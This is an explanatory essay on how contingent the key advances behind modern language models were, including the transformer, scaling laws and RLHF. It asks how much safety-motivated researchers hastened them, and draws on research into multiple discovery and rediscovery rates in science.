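# How contingent were the key advances behind modern language models, and how much did safety-motivated researchers speed them up?

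## The advances in question and what it means to have sped them up

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It generates text by repeatedly picking one of these, adding it to the text, and running again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their answers this way. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, but for decades it had few uses beyond speech recognition and autocomplete. A few advances between 2017 and 2022 led to ChatGPT, which gained an estimated 100 million users in two months. Some of the people behind those advances had taken up the work because they feared what advanced AI might do.

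### How the models work

Modern language models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training changes to reduce the network's errors. The networks of the mid-2010s processed text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so each step of the calculation had to wait for the previous one. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, dropped the running summary. For each position in the text, it calculates how relevant the other positions are (only the earlier ones, in a model that writes), converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix in information from the other positions. This operation, called attention, can run for all positions at once during training. Graphics chips are very good at doing many multiplications in parallel, so the same budget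 could now train a model on far more text.

The first stage of that training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word at each point in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the next word. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, which is different from being helpful. Given a question, it may reply with four more questions, as though it were continuing an exam paper.

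A scaling law predicts how good a pretrained model will be before anyone pays for it. It is a formula that gives the model's prediction error from its size, its data and its compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 had, for compute, roughly this form:

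error = (constant / compute)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%. The curve mattered despite these seemingly small gains because it held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could have some confidence that a much larger model would be better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes after pretraining and makes the model answer the question. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. After many thousands of such judgements, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* such that the scores reproduce the people's choices:

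probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the language model, by trial and error, towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained original. A simpler way to get a similar result is to have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Much of the argument over RLHF is about whether that would have been enough.

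Reasoning models go through one more stage of training, in which developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward it for solving them. The model learns to write long chains of intermediate steps before it answers.

### From 2017 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer. On the same day, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish a method for training game-playing agents and simulated robots on human comparisons. |
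| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1, a pretrained transformer. |
| October 2018 | Google releases BERT, a pretrained transformer for analysing text. |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. |
| September 2019 | OpenAI researchers apply RLHF to a version of GPT-2. |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish their scaling laws. |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ operations of training compute. |
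| December 2021 | OpenAI describes WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web. |
| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT, a GPT-3 with RLHF. |
| September 2022 | DeepMind describes Sparrow, a chatbot with RLHF. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1, the first widely available reasoning model. |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model, and explains how it made it. |
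| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra. |

The last entry shows how far the field has come. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra with major gains across science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. It also says OpenAI's leaders openly invoke artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

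ChatGPT came out two and a half years after GPT-3, and surprisingly little was invented in the second half of that period. *What just happened?* (Richard Ngo, 2026) reports that a researcher who was around the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF, and ChatGPT dropped the unreliable browsing. So the timing of ChatGPT depended on someone deciding to release it as well as on its techniques.

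### The dispute

Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, thinks that people who feared advanced AI greatly hastened it. He argues that people working in the name of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, advanced the state of the art at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They developed RLHF, several of them argued for larger models on the grounds that safety research needed them, and some worked on WebGPT. The usual defence is that someone else would soon have done the same. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge), gave Ngo a different reply. He accepts that much alignment work made AI easier to sell and so drew in investment, but he wants the benefits weighed as carefully as the harms.

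The two disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Ngo rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks it neglects Moore's law, the long steady fall in the price of computing. He also doesn't say he is confident that faster progress has been bad for the world; his complaint is mostly about how people reasoned. They still disagree about contingency, meaning how much an advance's date or form depended on the particular people who made it, which one can at least try to measure.

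The subject still provokes strong feelings. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company's safety practices, appointed Paul Christiano, the researcher most closely associated with RLHF, to its board. A commenter on the *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had historically led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with low integrity.

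### Who counts as safety-motivated

A safety-motivated researcher is someone who said at the time that they were doing the work to reduce risks from advanced AI. This excludes people who gave that reason only years later, and people who worried about AI in general but did the work for other reasons. Ngo suspects that many of the stated reasons were rationalisations. He may be right, but the definition doesn't require sincerity, because there is no reliable way to check it.

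Christiano clearly counts as a safety-motivated researcher, but only for his work on RLHF. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he was at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, led alignment research there and contributed foundational work on RLHF. He had begun writing about the approach in 2015 as a possible way to keep AI systems in line with what people want, and he saw it as the first step towards more elaborate schemes in which AI would help people to judge AI. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* names Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling of language models, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

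The transformer was just as clearly not the work of safety-motivated researchers. "Attention Is All You Need" came from eight researchers at Google who wanted machine translation that was more accurate and quicker to train. The paper reports translation scores and training times, and its case for the design doesn't mention the danger of advanced AI. Safety researchers therefore can't be blamed for speeding up the transformer, which underlies almost everything in the table, however contingent its invention turns out to have been.

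John Schulman is a harder case. According to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he cofounded OpenAI in December 2015 and led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. In 2016 he coauthored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of practical research problems in the field. But his main work was on reinforcement learning in general, including PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI later used for RLHF. Ngo remembers him defending WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. A member of the reinforcement learning team, commenting on the essay, remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously a bad argument. That recollection is decent evidence that people were making the argument at the time, which is what the test requires.

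The better-known evidence about Schulman's motives dates from 2024 and later, so it doesn't show why he built things in 2021 and 2022. CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'* quotes his wish, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, to "deepen my focus on AI alignment", and notes that he had been its head of alignment science. Fortune (2025) reported that within months he had left Anthropic for the startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. In July 2026 he signed an appeal for help with a slowdown plan (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The evidence from 2021 and 2022 suggests that safety motivated his work on WebGPT but probably not on PPO. His motive for ChatGPT is unclear, and Ngo has no firm memory of whether the team gave a safety case for the launch.

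Whether Schulman counts as safety-motivated matters because he is also the natural candidate for the "someone else" who would have done the work. Christiano has pointed to him as a person who would have built something equally good without any prior work on RLHF. If Schulman belongs with the safety-motivated researchers, his example can't show that people outside that group would have done the work. It is therefore best to make any estimate twice, once with him in the group and once with him outside it.

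### Three choices before any number

Asking how much safety-motivated researchers sped up these advances means comparing the actual world with an imaginary one. The question can't be answered until someone specifies what the imaginary world contains.

Estimates of how much safety-motivated researchers sped up an advance vary greatly depending on whether one imagines history without a person, a paper, a team or a whole company. If the scaling-laws paper had never been published, everyone at OpenAI would still have known its findings, so GPT-3 would have arrived on schedule and only outsiders would have lost time. Removing OpenAI would also remove Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. GPT-1 was mainly their project, so the effect would be hard to attribute to people who feared AI.

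A group can also speed up a field by more than the sum of its members' individual effects. Suppose Ann publishes a method in January, Ben would have had it by March, and Carla, at another company, would have reached it the following January. Losing Ann alone would delay the method by two months, and losing Ben alone wouldn't delay it at all, but losing both would delay it by a year. Something similar may have happened in 2022, when OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had chatbots with RLHF and, as Ngo points out, safety researchers were deeply involved in all three. Each could truthfully say that someone else would have done the work, even if that was not true of them as a group.

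This is one reason the estimates look so far apart. Christiano guesses that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A commenter on Ngo's essay, who was arguing that the effect was modest, put the upper bound for the whole safety community at two to four years. Both are rough guesses, but they don't contradict each other, because Christiano was estimating the effect of one person's work and the commenter was estimating the effect of the whole community's.

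The size of the speedup also depends on what the safety-motivated researchers would have done instead. They might have worked on theory, as Christiano did after leaving OpenAI in 2021, campaigned against the companies, or taken ordinary machine learning jobs and sped up progress from there. They might also have had the same ideas and not published them. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies complex systems of AI agents, says that in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models scratchpads to think on, saw that this would make the models more capable, and chose not to write it up.

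Commenters on Ngo's essay debated at length which alternative the safety community's actual record should be compared with. One argued that alignment would be in better shape, at today's level of capability, if everyone in AI safety had refused to work on capabilities. Another objected that this compared the real community with one that did only safety work, and that the natural comparison was with a world where the community had done nothing. By the first commenter's standard, they said, one could accuse effective altruists of harming animals because some of them work on other causes. Someone replied that alignment was probably no worse off than if the community had never existed, but was plausibly worse off than under obvious nearby strategies, such as staying out of the companies. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they address different questions. For a first estimate of the speed-up,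 the simplest assumption is that safety-motivated researchers would otherwise have done something with no effect on AI progress, and one can adjust from there.

Employers would adjust too. Marks observes that alignment work on products often competes with other work for staff, since a company can assign it to researchers who have no particular interest in safety. If a safety researcher had stayed away, the company might have replaced them with someone from another project. RLHF would then have arrived nearly on time, and the other project would have been delayed.

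The last choice is which later capability's arrival to measure. It could be a chatbot that the public can use, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, or a system that can carry out AI research by itself. A technique that brought the public chatbot forward by months might have brought the automated researcher forward by only days. Even for chatbots, the date a laboratory first had a good one differs from the date the public could first use one. Anthropic reportedly had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back. Without ChatGPT, then, some laboratory would still have had a good chatbot at about the same time, but the public could have got one much later.

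### The formula

With those choices made, the calculation is short:

speed-up = lead time × pass-through + indirect effects

Lead time is how much longer the field would have waited for an advance, or for a working substitute, if the people who made it had not done so. A substitute is a different method that would have done roughly the same job at the time. For example, training models to imitate well-written answers might have been a substitute for RLHF. Timelines of parallel work are the best evidence on lead time, and historical rates of rediscovery offer a starting guess where that evidence is lacking.

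Pass-through is the fraction of that lead time by which later, more capable systems arrive sooner. It will usually be less than one because those systems need many things at once. A system might require cheap enough chips, a willing investor and five separate techniques, and appear when the last of these arrives. Getting one technique early then brings the system forward only if that technique would otherwise have arrived last. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected pass-through is about 0.2, or a little less, since something else may have been nearly as late. Real development is messier, because people who get a method early spend the extra months improving it.

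To use invented numbers, an advance with a lead time of six months (about 182 days) and a pass-through of 0.2 has a direct speed-up of 182 × 0.2, or about 36 days. The result is very sensitive to both inputs. If the lead time could be anything from two to eighteen months, and the pass-through anything from 0.05 to 0.5, the speed-up ranges from three days to nine months.

Indirect effects need their own term because they work through money and rivalry. A technique can matter little to later systems while its success changes what everyone else decides to fund. ChatGPT, for example, contained few new techniques, yet Ngo calls its launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI because many billions of dollars followed. If an effect of that kind added two weeks to the invented example, the total would be about seven weeks. The total should count only the effect of money that arrived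 earlier than it otherwise would have, or that would never have arrived at all. If a rival's chatbot would have set off the same rush three months later, ChatGPT's launch brought that spending forward by only three months.

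## What research on multiple discovery says about replaceability

Nobody can observe lead time directly, because once an advance exists nobody else needs to make it. The closest evidence comes from multiple discoveries, in which two or more people or groups reach the same result independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted telephone filings to the patent office on the same day. The gap between the first and second discovery shows roughly how much later the advance would have come without the first discoverer. A starting estimate of lead time therefore depends on how often discoveries have a second discoverer and how far behind that person usually is.

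### Lists and the Poisson model

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, critics attacked it harshly for being vague about when two ideas count as the same. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434 over a decade of searching by hand. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) describes Simonton's collection as the largest so far. Merton (1963) noted that, for a century and a half, scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly observed that multiple discoveries happen.

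Merton concluded that every discovery is a multiple in principle. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that, on this view, singletons, which only one person ever made, are the discoveries that need special explanation. Part of Merton's evidence was the work of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist. Many of Cavendish's results stayed unknown after his death until other people rediscovered them. But the thesis is very hard to refute, because one can explain away any singleton by supposing that other researchers were working towards it and stopped when they read the first paper. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible" (quoted in Whitty 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*).

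None of the lists can show what share of discoveries were made more than once, because nobody listed the discoveries that had only one discoverer. Collectors also tend to notice famous discoveries first, and those may well have had the most rival discoverers.

One way round the missing denominator is to assume that successes fall at random. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. There is one person per apple on average, but about 368 apples get nobody, 368 get one person, 184 get two and 80 get three or more. These numbers follow the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events:

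probability of exactly k discoverers = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here *m* is the average number of discoverers per available idea. One can estimate *m* from the proportions of doubles, triples and quadruples in a list of multiples, then use it to estimate how many singletons the collector never recorded. In the apple example *m* is 1, so if one successful picker had stayed at home, the chance that someone else would have taken the same apple is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

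Li and colleagues found that real multiples don't fit this model. Their distribution has a long tail: a few ideas have far more discoverers than random picking would produce. To show this, they needed a way to find multiples automatically, and they used citations. For any paper, let *i* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is then

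D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A high D suggests that a paper displaced the work it built on, since later authors stopped citing that work. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They treated papers with the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries, because each had apparently displaced the same predecessor. The long tail appeared in this set, in Merton's and Simonton's lists, and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures.

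The citation method is shaky. Two papers can displace the same predecessor in different ways. Among the papers with the highest D, only 62% shared a field label with their own most-cited reference. That is far above chance, but more than a third apparently displaced something in another field. The index can also miss true twins. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that in an extreme case, a single citation from one twin paper to the other moves D from 1 to −1, the lowest possible value. The method would also have missed the transformer paper, which Li and colleagues list among ten breakthroughs that scientists nominated. Its D is 0.03, well below their threshold.

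Still, the long tail probably exists, because it also appears in the protein data, which don't depend on citations or on people remembering famous cases. It probably arises because the number of people pursuing an idea varies enormously from one idea to another. If so, an average rate of rediscovery describes few ideas well.

### How often a rival turns up

Measuring the rate of multiple discovery requires a whole population of discoveries, including those with a single discoverer. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to measure this rate in *How common is independent discovery?* and concludes that an academic project has roughly a 2 to 3% chance of losing out to an independent rival.

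The earliest attempt was a 1966 survey in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had beaten them to a result. About 63% said it had happened at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished at the time, which gives a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. These figures depend on the respondents' own judgement of what counted as being beaten.

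*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database before publication. The structure stays secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams both deposit the same protein before either result is public, neither can have copied the other's published work. Hill and Stein looked at 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017 and found 1,611 races of this kind. About 5% of projects were in a race, and 2.9% lost one.

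Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to guess the risk of being scooped on a very promising project. The average guess was 27%, more than three times the 8.1% that Hill and Stein found for comparable projects. Scientists in this field evidently think their rivals are closer than they are, which is a reason to be careful when someone recalls that another group was right behind.

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for technical terms that entered the field between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. By Clancy's count, 3,488 new terms turned up again in at least one later year, and more than one paper had introduced 197 of them (5.6%) in the same year, though some of those papers had authors in common. Painter and colleagues then examined five terms that recurred every year afterwards, such as "epigenome"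 and "exome". Of the 22 papers that had introduced them, 19 shared no authors and did not cite each other. But scientists in other fields were already using all five terms, so the study measures how often two groups import the same idea into a new field, which is presumably easier than having the idea in the first place.

Two other methods give much lower estimates. One, used by Michaël Bikard, was to search for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, about one for every 2,700 papers. The other method uses patent disputes. Until 2013, the United States granted patents to the first inventor, even if someone else had applied first, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 decisions in these disputes between 1998 and 2014,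 equivalent to about 0.02% of successful applications.

Neither figure is much use as a rate. Bikard's method can find a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers with accessible full text cite them together. The patent figure leaves out everyone who found an existing patent and so didn't apply. Clancy also tried a looser measure, based on how often examiners rejected a later application as unoriginal because of an older patent. His upper limit was about 8% of patents per decade, or 0.8% a year, but he hesitates to put much weight on it.

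The protein figure, 2.9%, is the most trustworthy of these, but it covers only the few months between deposit and publication, whereas Clancy treats 2 to 3% as the risk over a year. If the risk is constant over time, 2.9% in six months is about 6% a year, and 2.9% in two months is about 16% a year.

Other rivals were further behind. Most teams record when they collected their X-ray data, so Hill and Stein could identify those that were still analysing their data when another group's structure came out. In the races with usable dates, there were 1,778 of these teams, compared with 979 that had already deposited a structure. If that ratio holds generally, teams that lost at either stage account for about 8% of all projects. Teams usually deposit a year or two after collecting their data, so most of the slower teams would have finished within two years, which gives a rate of about 4% a year.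 This is probably a lower bound, because the data omit teams that gave up before depositing anything. For an ordinary protein structure, the rediscovery rate (the chance per year that someone else would make a discovery if its actual discoverer had not) is probably between 4 and 16%.

### From a yearly chance to a wait

If the chance of rediscovery is *p* each year and never changes, then

chance that nobody makes the discovery in n years = (1 − p)^n

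At 2% a year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years is 0.98^20, or 67%. At 3% it is 54%. By this arithmetic, if a typical paper had never been written, its result would more likely than not still be missing two decades later. If 2 to 3% is the risk over a two-year project, as Clancy allows it might be, the chance rises to between 74 and 82%. At 10% a year, the 20-year figure falls to 12%.

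| Chance of rediscovery per year | Average wait | Chance of nobody in 2 years | Chance of nobody in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 96% | 67% |
| 3% | 33 years | 94% | 54% |
| 10% | 9.5 years | 81% | 12% |
| 40% | 2 years | 36% | about 0.004% |
| 86% | 6 months | 2% | effectively zero |

Because of the long tail, applying the formula to the average rediscovery rate underestimates how many ideas would still be missing. Suppose that 90% of ideas have a 1% chance of rediscovery each year and the other 10% have a 15% chance. The average is 2.4%, which would imply that 62% of the ideas would still be missing after 20 years. The correct figure is 74%, because almost all of the ideas with a 15% chance would have been rediscovered by then, but about 82% of the others would still be missing.

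The chance also changes over time, sometimes abruptly. Whitty describes "unlocking" ideas, which suddenly put a result within many people's reach. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently made breakthroughs on how close together prime numbers can be. Both relied on a method that three other mathematicians had published in 2005, ending a stalemate of nearly twenty years. The 2013 breakthroughs suggest that many people in the field could have made them, but only once the 2005 method existed. The three who published that method may have been hard to replace.

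Whitty thinks that very difficult mathematical methods make simultaneous discovery less likely, because only a small circle of people can use them and those people coordinate. His example is a 1998 proof about colouring graphs, by a student of one of the leading experts on the necessary technique. He thinks the chance of someone else proving the same result that year must have been remote. Something similar could apply to AI experiments that only a few companies can afford.

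### Which ideas attract rivals

People compete for what they expect to be valuable. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only information available before work on it began. Clancy reports that proteins with higher predictions had many more teams working on them, and that the busiest group of similar proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Among completed projects, structures that teams had raced to solve averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Similarly, more valuable patents are more likely to block a later application for lack of originality.

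Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the greatest potential draw the most entrants, who then rush. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins, and that quality suffered. The gap between first and second place can therefore understate lead time, because the runner-up might have taken longer if the winner had never entered.

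Clancy's figure of 10% a year for the risk to an important idea is an assumption, used for illustration. The protein data allow a slightly better guess. Hill and Stein found a rate of 8.1% for promising projects, nearly three times the 2.9% for all projects. The higher rate comes from a subsample in which one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Multiplying the range for ordinary structures by the same factor gives roughly 10 to 40% a year, or an average wait of two to ten years.

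For an AI advance that many well-funded groups were trying to make, two years or less seems the better starting point. A protein has only one correct structure, but an AI company can often use a substitute for a particular advance, which gives it more ways to get a similar result. The field was also growing quickly, so the number of potential rivals rose every year. The range comes from a single branch of biology and two rough conversions, so a decent timeline should replace it wherever one exists.

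Clancy thinks science is far more fragile when an idea's value becomes clear only afterwards, because hardly anyone is looking for such ideas, and if the one person who is looking gives up, the next may not come along for decades. Whitty describes a theorem in group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. Mathematicians had overlooked Jordan's version, possibly because the theorem had little use until about the time of O'Nan and Scott's proofs, when they were close to classifying all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite group.

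A fair guess at lead time therefore depends on what people believed before the discovery. If several groups thought a method was the obvious next step, another group would plausibly have found it in a year or two. If most experts thought it was a waste of time, a low chance of discovery, such as 2 or 3% a year, is more realistic, at least until somebody demonstrates a use for it. The later importance of an advance, however great, is not evidence that many people were pursuing it.

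### When people or papers disappear

Cases in which a war, a border or an early death kept a researcher from contributing are better evidence of replaceability than multiple discoveries, in which both researchers were present.

The First World War split science into two camps, and Clancy describes a study of the effects by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike every year until the war ended. This suggests that scientists who are cut off from each other become less likely to make the same discoveries, but titles show topics rather than results, and the two sides' governments also set their scientists different problems.

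The Cold War lasted longer, and George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose work Clancy also discusses, studied what happened to American mathematics when the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold had developed whole subjects that Americans had barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had worked on it extensively.

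Yet researchers in the Soviet Union and North America both reached some of the most important results. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that if a computer could quickly solve one particular logic puzzle, it could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Leonid Levin found something roughly equivalent in Moscow at about the same time. Whitty adds that at least two other North American researchers could have reached the result. In the United States, Ray Solomonoff's work anticipated Kolmogorov's own theory of complexity, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

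Clancy compares knowledge in general to a tree with a sturdy trunk, whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere. It is uncertain whether Soviet and American mathematics fit that description. He says one could check how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart, but he doesn't know of anyone who has done it. The two sides were also never completely cut off from each other, and news of the biggest results was the most likely to get through.

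Deaths let researchers study the effect of losing a single scientist. In a 2010 paper, Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and found that their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) followed the fields of 452 such scientists. Collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but outsiders published about 8% more, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that became highly cited. Losing a leading scientist therefore seems to change a field's direction at least as much as it slows the field down. Neither paper can show how long a particular discovery would have been delayed without the scientist who made it, since most of these scientists had already made the discoveries that made them eminent.

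This suggests that the form of an advance is usually more contingent than its date. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic. Church used a notation for functions, and Turing used an imaginary machine. As Li and colleagues observe, computer science could have developed around Church's version instead. Textbooks would then look very different, though the result would have come at about the same time.

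### Reading a timeline of parallel work

A timeline of who published what, and when, is easy to misread.

The first question about a multiple discovery is whether the discoverers worked independently, because a rival who learned from the original discoverer tells us little about a world without that discoverer. David Hilbert and Albert Einstein arrived at the equations of general relativity within days of each other in November 1915, but Hilbert was working on a problem that Einstein had set up, using ideas that Einstein had been publishing since 1907. Losing Einstein in 1915 might therefore have delayed physics very little, while losing him in 1906 could have delayed it by many years.

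The number of multiple discoveries can vary greatly with how strictly one defines independence. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) traces how different fields came to use the same mathematics for systems on the verge of abrupt change. It counts between six and twelve convergent discoveries, depending on the definition. One borderline case is in neuroscience, where the researchers had cited the physicist Per Bak, a pioneer of the subject. Painter and colleagues offer three workable checks: whether the groups shared authors, cited each other, or drew on the same earlier papers. Two groups that share a source can still be independent of each other, but both may depend on the source's author.

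It also matters whether the results did the same job. Historians long treated the conservation of energy as a discovery that several people made at once. Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, thought these people had produced a jumble of separate pieces, which others soon put together into the theory. In engineering, a substitute may rest on a completely different idea, but a method that worked only on toy problems or cost a hundred times as much would not have been a substitute, even if the idea was similar.

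Sometimes people in a field know a result before anyone publishes it. In 1954 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, reported a theorem about the greatest flow that a network can carry. Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in Bratislava two years later. But Claude Shannon and his colleagues remarked in 1956 that communications engineers had apparently been taking the theorem for granted for some time, so the RAND researchers had no lead over those engineers. Publication dates can also overstate a lead when a company knows something that it hasn't published.

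Publication dates can also misstate the gap between teams. Hill and Stein describe two teams, one in Leiden and one in Irvine, California, that worked on the same pair of proteins. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden. The database then released Irvine's structure nine weeks before Leiden's, so the release dates make a one-week lead look like two months. For AI research, too, the useful dates are those of the first working result and the submission, if anyone has recorded them.

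Researchers also change course when a rival finishes first. Teams that learned of a competitor's protein structure before depositing their own took 1.4 years longer from data collection to deposit than teams that learned of it afterwards. Many used the time to add more proteins to the paper or to study what the protein does. If two teams' results appear two years apart on the timeline, the second team might therefore have finished within six months of the first had it not changed course, and a team that gave up may not appear at all. Patent records show a small sign of the same behaviour. When the US patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months, rather than when it granted the patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15%.

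An early publication can also help the runner-up. Protein researchers who saw the winning structure in time were more likely to use it as a template for their own, which makes the work easier. The second result then arrives sooner than it would have without the first, so the gap between the two understates how much the first team sped up the discovery. Interviews, drafts and grant applications from before the first publication are the best way to tell whether a rival was stopping, drifting or borrowing from the first result.

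Hindsight is the hardest of these problems to correct. Once people know the answer, they find it in older papers whose authors never saw it. By 1905 Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had written down much of the mathematics of special relativity, but both went on believing in the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, even after Einstein had shown how to do without it. A modern reader who looks only at the equations can easily think they were one small step from the theory. It helps to ask what the earlier researchers did next. We would expect them to pursue the key idea if they had it and saw its value, so if they moved on to something else, they were probably further from the advance than they now appear.

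Once a timeline has survived these checks, the conversion into a rate is simple:

rediscoveries per year = number of independent rediscoveries / years of waiting

If the average wait for a rediscovery is six months, there are about two rediscoveries a year (1 / 0.5). At that rate, shown in the last row of the table above, the chance of at least one rediscovery in a given year is 86%. Three independent rediscoveries within 18 months of the original would imply the same rate.

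A single gap is very weak evidence, though. If the only evidence is one rival that appeared after six months, and rediscoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, an 80% confidence interval for the average wait runs from less than three months to nearly five years. Four comparable advances whose gaps average six months narrow it to between about four and fourteen months. The estimate should also include advances with no rival, since people tend to remember the ones with a clear runner-up. Suppose three advances each had a rival after six months, and the developers of a fourth kept it secret for two and a half years without anyone else finding it. There were then three rediscoveries in four years of waiting, so the average wait is 16 months.

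## The transformer and pretraining: how close were others?

The transformer is a useful comparison because safety-motivated researchers did not develop it. Its lead time gives a rough idea of how long the field waits for a major advance when people have only ordinary scientific and commercial motives to pursue it. Pretraining took off a year later, mostly through other people's work, and raises the same question of how long the field would otherwise have waited.

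### How self-attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented a translation model built around self-attention, meaning attention between the words of a single text. Given the sentence "The dog slept because it was tired", the model starts with a vector for each word, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version. Three learned matrices turn each vector into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. To update the vector for "it", the model calculates a relevance score for each word by multiplying the query for "it" by that word's key, number by number, and adding up the products.

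Suppose that "dog" scores 2, "tired" scores 1, "slept" scores 0 and the other words are negligible. The model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum, which gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The output for "it" is a blend of the three words' values in those proportions, so it now contains information about the dog. For all the words at once, the calculation is

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

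Here Q, K and V hold every word's query, key and value, and *d* is the length of each key, which was 64. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing too large. If the numbers in the queries and keys are random with a variance of one, each score before that division is a sum of 64 products and has a standard deviation of 8. With scores that large, softmax gives nearly all the weight to one word, and training can barely change that weighting.

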